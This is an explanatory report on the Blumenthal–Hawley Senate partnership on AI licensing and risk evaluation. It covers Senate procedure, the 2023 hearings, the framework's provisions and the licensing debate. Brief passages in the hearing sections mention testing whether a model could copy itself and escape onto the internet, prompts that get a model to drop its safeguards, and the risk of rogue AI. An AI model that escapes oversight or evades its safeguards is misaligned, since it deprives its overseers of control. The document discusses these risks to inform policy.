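# The Blumenthal–Hawley Senate partnership on AI licensing and risk evaluation, 2023 to 2025

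## The two senators, their subcommittee and the Senate's rules

US Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, have worked together since 2023 on laws to govern artificial intelligence. They have made two main proposals. In September 2023 they published a framework that would require companies building powerful AI models to get a licence from an independent oversight body. In September 2025 they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, which would require developers to put their most advanced systems through a Department of Energy testing programme before release. Neither proposal had become law by December 2026.

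Senators outside the party leadership can pass very little alone, though they can propose almost anything. The fate of the two proposals therefore depended a good deal on the posts Blumenthal and Hawley held and on Senate rules that have nothing to do with AI.

### Blumenthal and Hawley

Blumenthal, born in 1946, entered the Senate in January 2011 after two decades as Connecticut's attorney general. Before that he had been a clerk at the US Supreme Court, the federal prosecutor for Connecticut and a state legislator. As attorney general he joined the states' lawsuit against the tobacco companies and the 1998 antitrust case against Microsoft. According to his office, he also helped lead a coalition of all 50 states that reached agreements with social networking sites on protecting children. He has done similar work in the Senate, where he held hearings on Facebook, Google, Twitter and TikTok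 as chair of a consumer protection subcommittee. His third term runs to January 2029. He is a senior Democrat and the party's top member on the Veterans' Affairs Committee, but he is not one of the party's floor leaders.

Hawley is more than thirty years younger than Blumenthal, but his early career was similar. He also went to Yale Law School, clerked at the Supreme Court and became a state attorney general, though he served only two years, from January 2017. In that office he sued opioid manufacturers, opened an investigation of Google and subpoenaed Facebook. He won his Senate seat in 2018 and again in 2024. LegiList's *Josh Hawley* lists his current term as ending in January 2031. Many Democrats know him best for announcing in December 2020, before any other senator, that he would object to certifying Joe Biden's election victory.

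His standing among Republicans is less clear. Everett (2025), in *Hawley warns Republicans*, called him "perhaps the chamber's truest populist", meaning that he sides with working-class voters against the party's corporate wing. Kuttner (2026) argued in *The Post-Trump Republican to Watch (and Watch Out For)* that this points the party in a very different direction from its other presidential contenders. Donald Trump strongly supported both of his Senate campaigns, but the two have since clashed in public. According to Axios' *Hawley's moves toward 2028 bid annoy White House* (2026), Trump called him a "second-tier senator" in 2025 after he backed a ban on stock trading by lawmakers, and attacked him again in January 2026 over a vote to limit the president's war powers.

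Hawley has also disagreed with the president on AI. Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026) ranked him among the most vocal Republican sceptics of the technology and described him as a possible presidential contender in 2028. That possibility gives colleagues a reason to wonder how much presidential ambition motivates his AI campaign. Goddard's *Josh Hawley Rules Out 2028 Run for President* (2026) noted that he said in September 2026 he had "no intention" of running, but Fox News' *Senate Republican opens door to possibility of mounting a presidential bid* later reported that he seemed to be reconsidering.

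### The panel they led in 2023 and 2024

The Senate does its detailed work in committees, each with authority over certain subjects, and most committees have smaller subcommittees. The Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law dates from 2011 and lapsed in 2019. Dick Durbin, the committee's new Democratic chair, revived it in February 2021 to deal with "timely legal issues", as his office put it in *Durbin, Grassley Announce Subcommittees and Subcommittee Chairs and Ranking Members* (2021). Its remit includes the privacy implications of new technologies, which was broad enough for it to take up AI.

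The majority party in the Senate holds every committee and subcommittee chair. Democrats had the majority in 2023 and 2024, so Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee, which had five other Democrats. Hawley led the five Republicans as ranking member, the title for the senior member of the minority party. The chair alone decides when to hold hearings and on what topics, but the ranking member usually gets to invite some of the witnesses. A chair who wants a joint proposal also has good reason to plan the hearings with the ranking member from the start.

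Hearings are the main thing a subcommittee can produce. Senators question witnesses in public, often under oath, and the answers go on the record. The best-known example from this partnership is the panel's May 2023 hearing, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified. People can decline an invitation to testify, but a subpoena, a formal legal order, obliges them to appear. When Hawley invited Altman to a different subcommittee's hearing in September 2026, Altman declined, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the Friday before.

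A subcommittee can hold hearings, but only its full committee can vote to "report" a bill to the Senate floor. The Senate Judiciary Committee counted 145 full-committee hearings and 88 subcommittee hearings in Durbin's four years as chair. It reported 56 bills in that time, on subjects from immigration to gun violence. Blumenthal and Hawley could therefore draw attention to AI licensing whenever they liked, but they needed Durbin and a majority of the committee to advance a bill.

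### What changed in January 2025

Republicans won the Senate in the November 2024 elections and took over the committee chairs in January. Chuck Grassley of Iowa replaced Durbin as chair of the Judiciary Committee, as the committee announced in *Grassley Resumes Judiciary Committee Chairmanship*. The committee's February announcement, *Grassley, Durbin Announce Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Assignments for the 119th Congress*, lists Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, as chair of the privacy and technology panel and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota as ranking member. Blumenthal and Hawley stayed on the panel as ordinary members.

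Hawley became chair of a different Judiciary panel, the Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, with Durbin as ranking member and Blumenthal as a member. Hawley still chaired it in August 2026, when he held a hearing there on companies that set prices with AI and harvested consumer data (Yarborough, 2026, *Hawley Exposes Predatory AI Surveillance Pricing, Consumer Data Harvesting in Subcommittee Hearing*). Both senators also sit on the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, where Hawley chairs another subcommittee.

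When the two senators introduced the 2025 bill, neither still led the subcommittee they had led together, and the bill did not come out of it. Their roles had also swapped, with Hawley, now in the majority, as sponsor and Blumenthal as cosponsor. Hawley's new chairmanships let him call more hearings but gave him no more control over markups or the floor than Blumenthal had in 2023, which limited the advantage of having a majority-party sponsor.

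### The route of a Senate bill

Any senator can introduce a bill without anyone's approval whenever the Senate is in session. The bill gets a number and a sponsor, and other senators can add their names as cosponsors, an easy way to signal support. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, an entry in the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, showed one Democratic cosponsor and no Republicans as of December 2025, so nobody had joined Blumenthal and Hawley in the bill's first two months.

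In the next step, referral, the Senate's parliamentarian, its adviser on procedure, matches each bill to a committee by its main subject, regardless of which committees the sponsor sits on. The committee's chair then decides whether to schedule a markup, the meeting at which members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full Senate. Most bills never get a markup, and the chair does not have to formally reject them or give a reason.

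A bill reported by a committee joins many others waiting for the full Senate, and the majority leader largely decides which come up. Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, was majority leader in 2023 and 2024, and John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, took over in 2025. The leader has to be selective because contested bills take up a lot of time. Senators can keep debating a bill unless 60 of the 100 vote to end debate, a step called cloture. Opponents can usually force two cloture votes, one on whether to take up the bill and one on the bill itself. Each requires a wait of at least a day before the vote and allows up to 30 hours of debate after it.

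A bill needs only a simple majority for final passage, but it must survive cloture first, so in practice the Senate "requires 60 votes to pass most legislation" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Democrats and their allies held 51 seats in 2023, and Republicans began 2025 with 53, so neither party could have passed an AI law if the other united against it. This is the plainest practical argument for a partnership like this one, although the two senators would still need 58 more votes.

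A bill can pass more quickly by unanimous consent. A senator asks the chamber to pass it without a recorded vote, and it passes unless a senator objects. The Senate clears a lot of uncontroversial business this way, but a bill to regulate one of the country's richest industries would probably draw an objection. Sponsors sometimes try anyway, because an objection puts an opponent on record. They can also try to attach their text to a larger bill that Congress is bound to pass, such as the annual defence authorisation.

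The House of Representatives must then pass the same text. The Speaker and the majority leadership control the floor there, and a simple majority is enough to pass a bill. Congress can override a presidential veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. Bills that have not become law when a two-year Congress ends lapse, and their sponsors must start again by reintroducing them. The deadline for S. 2938 is 3 January 2027.

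### A framework is not a bill

The 2023 framework never entered this process because it was an outline of principles. It had no bill number, and no committee could mark it up. It described what the law should do. Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, quotes its central line on coverage: "[c]ompanies developing sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models should be required to register." A bill would have to define "sophisticated" and specify who appoints the regulators, what penalty a company faces for ignoring them, and where the funding comes from.

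Leaving those questions open lets two senators who disagree on details commit publicly to a direction and hear objections before drafting. But it also leaves most of the hard disagreements unresolved, because they are in the details. Blumenthal knew the outline was a first step, and said at the time that he hoped to have a "detailed legislative proposal" ready by the end of 2023.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so the models that qualify change as the technology improves. A frontier model of 2023 was well behind by 2026. Because a law needs a more stable definition, drafters often use *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The 2025 bill uses this measure to decide who is covered. For language models, a common rule of thumb estimates training compute by multiplying six by the number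 of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and by the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The measure appeals to regulators mainly because a developer can work it out before training starts, but it is only loosely related to capability.

A *licence* is permission that a developer must hold before building or releasing a model, and the government can refuse or revoke it. Operators of nuclear power plants need a similar licence. *Registration* is much less demanding. The developer tells a regulator who it is and what it is building, but doesn't need approval to proceed. Lobbyists in Washington register with Congress in this way. The 2023 framework called for a licensing regime in its heading but for companies to "register" in the text below, so readers could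 reach quite different conclusions about how strict it was.

*Evaluation* means testing a model to find out what it can do and how it behaves, including when someone tries to make it misbehave. Testers might check whether a model can break into a computer network, or whether a cleverly worded request gets it to drop its safeguards. An evaluation by itself only provides information, but it becomes more like a licence when the law makes release depend on it. The 2025 bill would bar developers from deploying a covered system until they had complied with the programme, Axios reported in *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*.

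### Timeline

The partnership continued after the Senate majority changed. In 2026 the two were still pressing for a vote on their bill and questioning companies together, most recently Google over its marketing to schoolchildren, according to the St. Louis Post-Dispatch's *Josh Hawley continues push against AI companies' inroads into schools* (2026).

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 16 May 2023 | Sam Altman of OpenAI testifies before the Blumenthal–Hawley subcommittee |
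| 14 June 2023 | The pair introduce a bill to deny AI companies the liability shield that protects online platforms |
| 25 July 2023 | The subcommittee holds a hearing on principles for regulating AI |
| 8 September 2023 | The pair announce the framework, with its licensing regime |
| 12 September 2023 | The subcommittee holds a hearing on AI legislation |
| 17 September 2024 | Former employees of AI companies testify before the subcommittee |
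| January–February 2025 | Republicans take over the Senate's chairs; Blackburn succeeds Blumenthal on the technology panel |
| July 2025 | The pair introduce a bill to protect content creators from AI |
| 29 September 2025 | Hawley introduces S. 2938, with Blumenthal as cosponsor |
| October 2025 | The pair introduce the GUARD Act, on chatbots and minors |
| September 2026 | The pair write to congressional leaders asking for a vote on S. 2938 |
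| 30 September 2026 | Blumenthal urges support for S. 2938 at a hearing that Hawley chairs on AI agents and hacking |
| October 2026 | The pair ask Google to explain its marketing to children in classrooms |
| December 2026 | S. 2938 has not become law, with a month of the Congress left |

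## The 2023 hearings behind the licensing proposal

Blumenthal's subcommittee held a series of hearings titled "Oversight of A.I.". Nine witnesses testified in 2023, three each on 16 May, 25 July and 12 September. The senators announced the framework on 8 September, so the May and July witnesses could have influenced it, but the September witnesses were commenting on a finished text.

Five of the nine witnesses were company executives and four were academics. The table gives the positions they took under oath, as recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcripts of the May hearing (*Oversight of A.I.*, 2024), the July hearing (same title, 2024) and the September hearing (2025).

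| Witness | Asked for or accepted | Opposed or doubted | Commercial interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI (May) | An agency that licenses the most capable models and can withdraw the licence; safety tests before release; independent audits | A six-month pause in development; heavy burdens on start-ups and researchers | OpenAI would need a licence |
| Christina Montgomery, chief privacy and trust officer of IBM (May) | Rules for particular uses, strictest where the risk is greatest; impact assessments; liability for lack of reasonable care | Regulating the technology itself; at first, a new agency | IBM sells AI to other businesses |
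| Gary Marcus, emeritus professor at New York University (May) | Safety review before mass release, as for new drugs; an agency that can recall products; an international body | Trusting companies' promises; relying on lawsuits alone | Had founded AI companies |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic (July) | Compulsory safety tests, some by outsiders; money for the science of testing; secure supply chains | Uncontrolled release of the largest future models | Anthropic's models would face the tests |
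| Yoshua Bengio, University of Montreal (July) | Licences, audits and liability; research on defences against rogue AI | Further public release of large trained models; splitting oversight among many agencies | None raised |
| Stuart Russell, University of California, Berkeley (July) | Licences and an agency; a kill switch; forced recall of systems that break the rules | Self-regulation | None raised |
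| Brad Smith, president of Microsoft (September) | Licences for advanced models and high-risk uses; an independent agency | Leaving every AI problem to one agency | Microsoft builds AI and had invested in OpenAI |
| William Dally, chief scientist of Nvidia (September) | Stricter licensing in high-risk sectors when necessary; lighter rules elsewhere | The idea that general AI could escape human control | Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on |
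| Woodrow Hartzog, Boston University law professor (September) | Bans on some uses, such as predictive policing; rules on design; duties of loyalty and care | Relying on audits, transparency and ethics codes | None raised |

Support for licensing came from researchers as well as from companies that stood to gain from it. Altman and Smith asked for licences that their own companies would need, which is a reason for some suspicion, since a large company can afford a licence more easily than a small rival can. But Marcus, Bengio and Russell also wanted licences and had no leading model to protect, while IBM was reluctant.

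Commercial interest is easier to see in some of the details. Dally said that no country or company controls a chokepoint in AI development, a view that suits a firm that sells chips worldwide. Amodei had told the July hearing that chip production has substantial bottlenecks. Altman said he owned no equity in OpenAI and wanted regulators to concentrate on the few leading companies, including his own. GeekWire (2023) called this "a marked contrast from tech leaders of the past". Fortune (2023) reported that he and other industry leaders still warned against rules they considered heavy-handed.

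None of the nine witnesses spoke for small start-ups or for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These groups probably had the most to lose from licensing. Stability AI, which released such models, submitted a letter for the May hearing but did not testify.

### May: who would need a licence, and why

Altman raised licensing in his opening statement, but Lindsey Graham did the most to get clear answers from the witnesses. Graham, the senior Republican on the full Judiciary Committee, attended as a guest of the subcommittee. He noted that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and asked whether AI tools should need a licence too. Altman said yes, and agreed that the agency issuing it should be able to take it away. Marcus "absolutely" supported an agency. Montgomery did not think the country needed one,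 and said only that some tools might need a licence.

Montgomery proposed instead to regulate AI where it affects people, for instance in elections, and leave the underlying technology alone. Existing regulators could start on this immediately. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, replied that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and Montgomery agreed. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, raised the more basic difficulty that the same chatbot can write a joke or help with election fraud. Rules for each use are hard to apply to a product with almost unlimited uses, and this is probably the best argument for regulating the model itself. By the end of the hearing, Montgomery had told another senator that she could imagine a specialised agency after all.

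Hirono was also sceptical of licensing. When Altman said that AI-generated images should carry a label, she said that Congress could require labels without creating a licensing scheme. He agreed and said that he wanted licences mainly for future systems, as AI approached *artificial general intelligence*, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. This narrowed his case considerably, because much of the hearing dealt with false information, copyright and privacy, which he was not proposing licences to solve.

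Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked how a law would identify which models needed a licence. Altman said the easiest way was to set a threshold of computing power and adjust it as algorithms became more efficient, but he preferred to test what a model could do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He had already told John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, that testers should check whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. The framework did not specify which test to use.

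### July: dangerous capabilities

The July witnesses spent more time on catastrophic risks. Amodei described a six-month study that Anthropic had carried out with biosecurity specialists. People cannot learn some steps in making a biological weapon from Google or textbooks, and the study found that the AI of the time could fill in a few of these steps, incompletely and unreliably. He extrapolated that there was a substantial risk of models supplying all the missing steps within two to three years. He wanted every new model to pass safety tests before release, and was open to either a new or an existing agency running them.

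Amodei also acknowledged that the tests were poor. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he said that developers could not easily find all of a system's bad behaviour without first releasing it widely, which creates the risk. He warned that if regulators could not measure danger, their approval would be a rubber stamp. This is a serious problem for any licence that depends on testing, and he proposed funding research on measurement at the same time.

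Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, wanted licences that required holders to evaluate and reduce harm. He guessed that the right regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps 100 times less likely, but it would not stop people who ignored the law, so he also asked for public research on defences. Russell doubted that any agency could keep up with the industry's spending, which he put at roughly $10 billion a month for start-ups pursuing general AI. He instead proposed forcing companies to withdraw any system that broke certain rules, such as by helping terrorists build weapons, until they could show it would never do so again. That threat would give companies a strong reason to learn how their systems worked.

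Blumenthal seems to have made up his mind about licensing before the three July witnesses spoke. His opening statement at that hearing called for a "licensing regime for companies that are engaged in high-risk AI development", and he used the same phrase to present the framework in September. He had read the witnesses' written testimony by then, so it may have influenced him, but Altman and Graham had put the idea on the record ten weeks earlier. Outside the subcommittee, the executive director of CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, told a House committee in June that the country might need a new body to license AI software.

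### What Blumenthal and Hawley asked

Blumenthal asked mostly about how oversight would work. In May he asked whether independent laboratories could publish scorecards on AI models, like the nutrition labels on food. In July he asked whether companies should have to report serious failures, as airlines do, and whether the law should set qualifications for testers. He contrasted Anthropic's use of biosecurity experts with another company's reported use of graduate students. Drawing on his career in law enforcement, he also told the May witnesses that their companies would "run circles" around a regulator that lacked money and scientific expertise.

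Hawley was more interested in who would control the technology and who would bear the consequences of its mistakes. In May he cited research suggesting that language models could predict public opinion, and asked what campaigns or foreign governments might do with that ability. In July he questioned Amodei about Google's investment in Anthropic, reportedly $300 million for at least a tenth of the company, and about the industry's dependence on chips from Taiwan. He also raised a report that workers in Kenya had earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour, on average, screening disturbing material for ChatGPT. In September he pressed Smith to raise the minimum age for Microsoft's Bing chatbot from 13, but Smith would not promise to do so.

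Their offices also described the July hearing differently. Senator Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), highlighted Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms, supply chains and offshored jobs. Senator Blumenthal's office, in *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders About Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, began with election security.

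They disagreed most about the agency. Hawley said in May that an agency might work, but that regulators usually end up controlled by the industries they are supposed to watch. He preferred to "let people sue". Marcus objected that a lawsuit can take a decade and that existing law has gaps, for instance on mass misinformation. Hawley answered that the threat of being sued is powerful in itself.

By July Blumenthal was also talking about captured agencies, and he called private lawsuits a good check on them. This made it possible to combine the two approaches, with Hawley's right to sue backing up Blumenthal's regulator. But the transcripts do not show how Hawley came to accept licensing. He did not argue for it at either of the hearings that preceded the framework.

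### Tracing the framework to the testimony

*Oversight of AI* (2023), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, divides the framework into five recommendations: licensing, legal accountability, national security, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. Most of their contents had been raised in some form at the May and July hearings, but the senators may well have got the ideas elsewhere.

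The link between the hearings and the framework is clearest for the licence and the independent oversight body, which Altman, Marcus, Bengio and Russell had all supported. The senators made an important change on audits, which Altman and Bengio had wanted to be independent. Blumenthal said in July that he would prefer the new regulator to do the auditing, and the framework gave it that power. The framework also named facial recognition as a high-risk use that should require a licence, and called for the regulator to report on AI's economic effects. No witness in May or July had proposed either, although both panels discussed jobs.

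The accountability section came more from the senators than from the witnesses. Hawley proposed the right to sue. He, Graham and Durbin had also raised Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Altman did not claim its protection for OpenAI, so the senators met little resistance when they proposed to exclude AI from it. Bengio asked for liability, but only after Blumenthal and Hawley had introduced their June bill on it.

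On national security, the framework was closer to Amodei's position than to Hawley's. Hawley had asked whether the United States should restrict components made in China. Amodei suggested worrying about American technology ending up in the wrong hands, and the framework called for export controls.

Transparency had the broadest support. Marcus and Montgomery wanted companies to disclose what data they trained their models on, Russell wanted people to have a right to know when they were dealing with a machine, and Amodei favoured watermarks on AI-generated content. Blumenthal suggested that serious failures be reported, and all three July witnesses endorsed the idea.

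The origins of the consumer section are harder to trace. In July, Blumenthal used "safety brakes", a term he credited to Microsoft, to mean a way to shut down an out-of-control system. In Crowell & Moring's summary, the brakes include notice and human review when AI makes decisions about people, which is closer to Montgomery's request in May that consumers be able to reach a real person. Altman had supported letting people keep their data out of training. Hawley wanted to also consider making companies pay for the data, but Bengio replied that a model's output often cannot be traced to particular data. The framework proposed control over personal data but did not mention payment. Its strict limits on AI for children reflect warnings from Hawley and Ossoff, since no earlier witness had proposed such limits.

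The five recommendations, as Crowell & Moring summarised them, do not include Russell's request for forced recalls, Bengio's for research on defences or Amodei's for funding for better tests. Hawley listed workers first among his priorities in July, but the framework has no section on them. Blumenthal acknowledged in September that it did not deal directly with unemployment.

### September: the framework meets its critics

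Blumenthal opened the September hearing by inviting criticism, and asked Smith whether a licence and an oversight body would be enough. Smith called licensing indispensable for the most advanced models and some high-risk uses, and compared it to a driving licence. But he did not want a single AI agency to replace every other regulator. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, would still approve medicines and would need to learn to assess AI for itself.

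Dally told the senators that uncontrollable general AI was science fiction, and that people could stay safe by keeping a human between an AI's output and anything dangerous. According to Crowell & Moring, however, he warned in his written testimony that the next generation of models might have unexpected abilities that were hard to detect, and said developers should not release them before they were safe.

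Hartzog made the most fundamental criticism. He argued that companies turn audits, assessments and certifications into box-ticking exercises that legitimize harmful business models without changing them. A licensing system depends heavily on these checks. He thought lawmakers should first ask whether some systems should exist at all, and he wanted outright bans on emotion recognition and on biometric surveillance in public places.

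Blumenthal still had to persuade his own subcommittee to support the framework. Kennedy, a Republican member, made the most discouraging comment about its prospects, saying that senators were "not nearly ready" to write a well-designed AI bill and would more likely take "baby steps", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. He suggested a short bill requiring companies to tell consumers when content came from AI and who owned the system.

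He said at the September hearing that more hearings would follow, because other senators needed to understand the issue before they would join a coalition. A year later, on 17 September 2024, the subcommittee heard from former employees of AI companies, but their testimony came too late to shape the framework.

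## What the 2023 framework proposed, and the dispute over licensing

Blumenthal and Hawley's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, which Blumenthal's office published, is about 500 words long. Blumenthal called it the "first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for AI protections, according to Inside Privacy. Most of the later argument was about licensing, the first of the framework's five parts, because a licence would let the government stop a company from releasing a model before the model had harmed anyone.

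### Liability, exports, disclosure and children

The accountability section would make AI companies liable when their models breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other legally recognised harms. The oversight body could take action against them, and victims could sue them directly under a private right of action. Congress would also make clear that Section 230 does not cover AI, which was the aim of the bill the two senators had introduced in June.

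The senators did not say whether a victim would have to prove that the company had been careless. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the proposal, suggested in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) that victims should not have to prove this when a model caused more than $100 million in damage.

The same part includes the framework's only outright bans, which would cover sexual deepfakes of real people made without their consent, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and election interference.

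The senators wanted export controls, sanctions and other restrictions to keep advanced AI models, chips and related equipment from China, Russia and other adversaries, and from countries responsible for gross human rights violations. Models are much harder to control than chips because someone can copy a model file across a border in minutes.

Under the framework's transparency provisions, developers would have to tell users and business customers about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and give independent researchers the data they needed to evaluate its performance. Users would have a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system, and providers would have to watermark deepfakes or label them by other technical means. The oversight body would run a public database of models and serious failures.

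The consumer part of the framework would give people control over their personal data. It would also require companies that use AI in high-risk or consequential situations to adopt "safety brakes", meaning notice and human review. The senators wanted "strict limits" on generative AI involving children but did not specify them.

### How the licence would work

The framework would require companies to register with the independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. It uses the word "register", but its next sentence sets conditions for a licence. According to News 12's *Sens. Blumenthal, Hawley work on bill to protect public* (2023), Blumenthal described the plan as requiring AI companies to apply for licensing.

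An applicant would give the body information about its models and maintain four programmes:

- risk management, to find and reduce the dangers of its models
- testing before deployment
- data governance, meaning rules for how it collects and handles data
- reporting of adverse incidents

The body could audit "companies seeking licenses". Literally, that covers applicants but not companies that already have a licence, though the senators probably meant both. The body would also cooperate with other enforcers. Blumenthal and Hawley, both former state attorneys general, suggested considering whether state attorneys general should be able to enforce the rules as well. The body's staff would follow strong conflict-of-interest rules, to reduce the risk of capture and of a "revolving door" between regulator and industry. The body would also monitor AI and report on its economic effects, including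 on jobs.

All four conditions concern the company's procedures. A developer would need a testing programme, but the framework doesn't require the model to pass the tests. A later bill could have added that requirement. Without it, a company could keep its licence by doing the paperwork well. Woodrow Hartzog made a similar complaint about audits at the September hearing.

Readers also disagreed about whether companies would need the licence to develop models or to deploy them. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) reported that only licensed companies could work on models like GPT-4, and the Center for AI Policy also understood it as a licence to develop them. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues understood it as a licence to deploy them in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024). The wording supports both readings, since companies "developing"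 models must register but the testing is "pre-deployment".

A development licence could prevent a training run, while a deployment licence could only keep the finished model off the market. The nuclear industry, which Lindsey Graham had offered as a model in May, has both kinds. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) points out that a company needs one approval to build a reactor and another to operate it.

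### Two products under the scheme

The senators left out five things that a licensing law would need: a threshold for coverage, grounds for refusing a licence, penalties, the choice of agency, and a policy on open-weight models. These details would greatly affect how the law treated, for example, a company building a language model about as capable as GPT-4, or one selling software that matches faces in camera footage to a list of suspects.

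| Question | Language model | Facial recognition software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does it need a licence? | Yes, GPT-4 is a named example. No answer for a slightly weaker model. | Yes, facial recognition is a named example. No answer on whether unlocking a phone is as "high-risk" as police use. |
| When must the company apply? | No answer. It could be before training or before release. | No answer. It could be before development, before sale, or when a customer first uses it in a high-risk situation. |
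| What must it register? | Information about the model. No answer on whether this includes the training data or test results. | Information about the model. No answer on whether this includes the list of customers. |
| What must it have in place? | The four programmes. No answer on which dangers to test for. | The four programmes. No answer on how many false matches are acceptable. |
| Who decides, and how? | The oversight body, perhaps after an audit. No answer on which agency it is, the grounds for refusal, the deadline or appeals. | The same body, with the same gaps. No answer on whether it could reject software that works well but has an objectionable use. |
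| Does an update need a new licence? | No answer. | No answer. |
| What follows a serious failure? | The company reports it, the public database records it, and victims can sue. No answer on fines or withdrawal of the licence. | The same, and a person can ask for human review. No answer if a police force made the decision, because this duty falls on "companies". |

The gap on police forces is probably a drafting error, but it matters because they are obvious customers for this software. A more basic problem is that licensing applies to the developer, while the danger comes from how the software is used. A phone maker and a police force could use the same face-matching software, and its developer may not know what every customer plans to do with it.

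GPT-4 had been on the market since March 2023, so the first companies to apply for licenses would already have had products in use. The senators did not say whether those products could stay on sale while the oversight body considered the applications.

A third company might release a similar model with open weights. It could test the model first, but afterwards it would see little of how people used it, so its incident reports would be incomplete. Withdrawing its licence would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

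The framework's supporters knew it needed more detail. The Center for AI Policy wanted legislation to include specific criteria for which AI systems it covered, which the oversight body would adjust as training methods became more efficient. It also proposed quickly exempting systems that clearly posed no catastrophic risk, such as those used for fraud detection.

### The argument for licensing

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) set out the main case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation*, two months before the framework. The 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They gave three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and models can spread quickly through leaks, theft or open release.

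The authors argued that fines and lawsuits come after the harm, so it makes sense to require permission first if the harm could be very large. They compared this to aviation, drug manufacturing and banking. They thought a deployment licence might not be enough, because people can steal a model before its release and companies often use models internally or test them on a small scale first. A development licence could require strong security and a risk assessment before training. They noted that the United States already requires special certification for experimental aircraft and registration for most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens.

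The idea had some public support. Anderljung and colleagues cited a January 2022 poll in which 52 per cent of Americans favoured government approval of certain AI systems before release, and a later survey in which 70 per cent did.

But they also wrote that licensing was "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities". They did not think that the models then in use had shown dangerous abilities of this kind, and they warned that licensing those models could be excessive. Blumenthal and Hawley went further than the paper, which made the best-known case for licensing, by using GPT-4, a model already in use, as their example.

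The Center for AI Policy sided with the senators. It thought advanced models were already developing dangerous abilities, such as helping non-experts cause pandemics. The evidence for this was weak in 2023. In the best-known study, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had students without scientific training question chatbots for an hour, and the chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar information on Wikipedia.

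The evidence on cyberattacks was much stronger by 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities, and the announcement led to an executive order on frontier models in June, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Someone who thought the senators were wrong to include GPT-4 might still accept a licence for a model like Mythos.

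### Capture by large firms

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argued that the lobbying for licences was itself a form of regulatory capture. If it succeeded, they expected AI companies to gain even more influence and to dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders. They also worried that if a few companies supplied everyone's models, one security flaw could affect thousands of apps, and a job applicant could be rejected by every employer that used the same screening tool.

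The R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* made a similar case from a free-market position. It argued that regulators of a single industry are the most prone to capture, partly because the agency and the established companies both dislike disruption. Companies that help write the first rules can also use them to raise their rivals' costs.

Guha and colleagues looked for evidence in other licensed fields. One study they cited put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion. That figure covers research and development as well as approval, so it is a poor guide to the burden of a licence. Their evidence on lobbying is more relevant. They cited research linking lobbying by physicians' groups to a higher chance that a state would require licences for health care occupations. But they also cited studies finding that licensing had improved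 the quality of health services, so licences may bring some public benefit even when the profession has lobbied for them.

The framework's conflict-of-interest rules were a partial answer, since they could stop an official from approving a model and then taking a job with its developer but would not reduce the cost of applying. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that regulation can strengthen established companies, and suggested subsidies for smaller developers. They also listed precautions against capture, such as making regulators wait before joining the industry and involving a wide range of groups in writing the rules. The right to sue would be another check, as Blumenthal had said in July. For small companies, the cost of a licence would depend mostly on where Congress set the threshold, which the senators had left open.

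### Open-weight developers and enforcement

Kapoor and Narayanan also thought that a licence would be impossible to enforce without extraordinary government powers, because malicious developers could ignore it and training was becoming cheap enough for many people to try. They estimated that Falcon, one of the best open models of the time, had cost less than $1 million to train on 384 graphics processors over 60 days. At the hourly rental prices they cited, $1.44 to $4.10 per processor, those 60 days (about 553,000 processor-hours) would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, so their estimate depends on a price near the bottom of the range. Many companies and universities could afford even the higher figure.

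They expected training costs to keep falling. The cost of training an image recognition system to the same standard had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. They argued that licensing would work for a few years at best, until too many people could build a given model for anyone to police.

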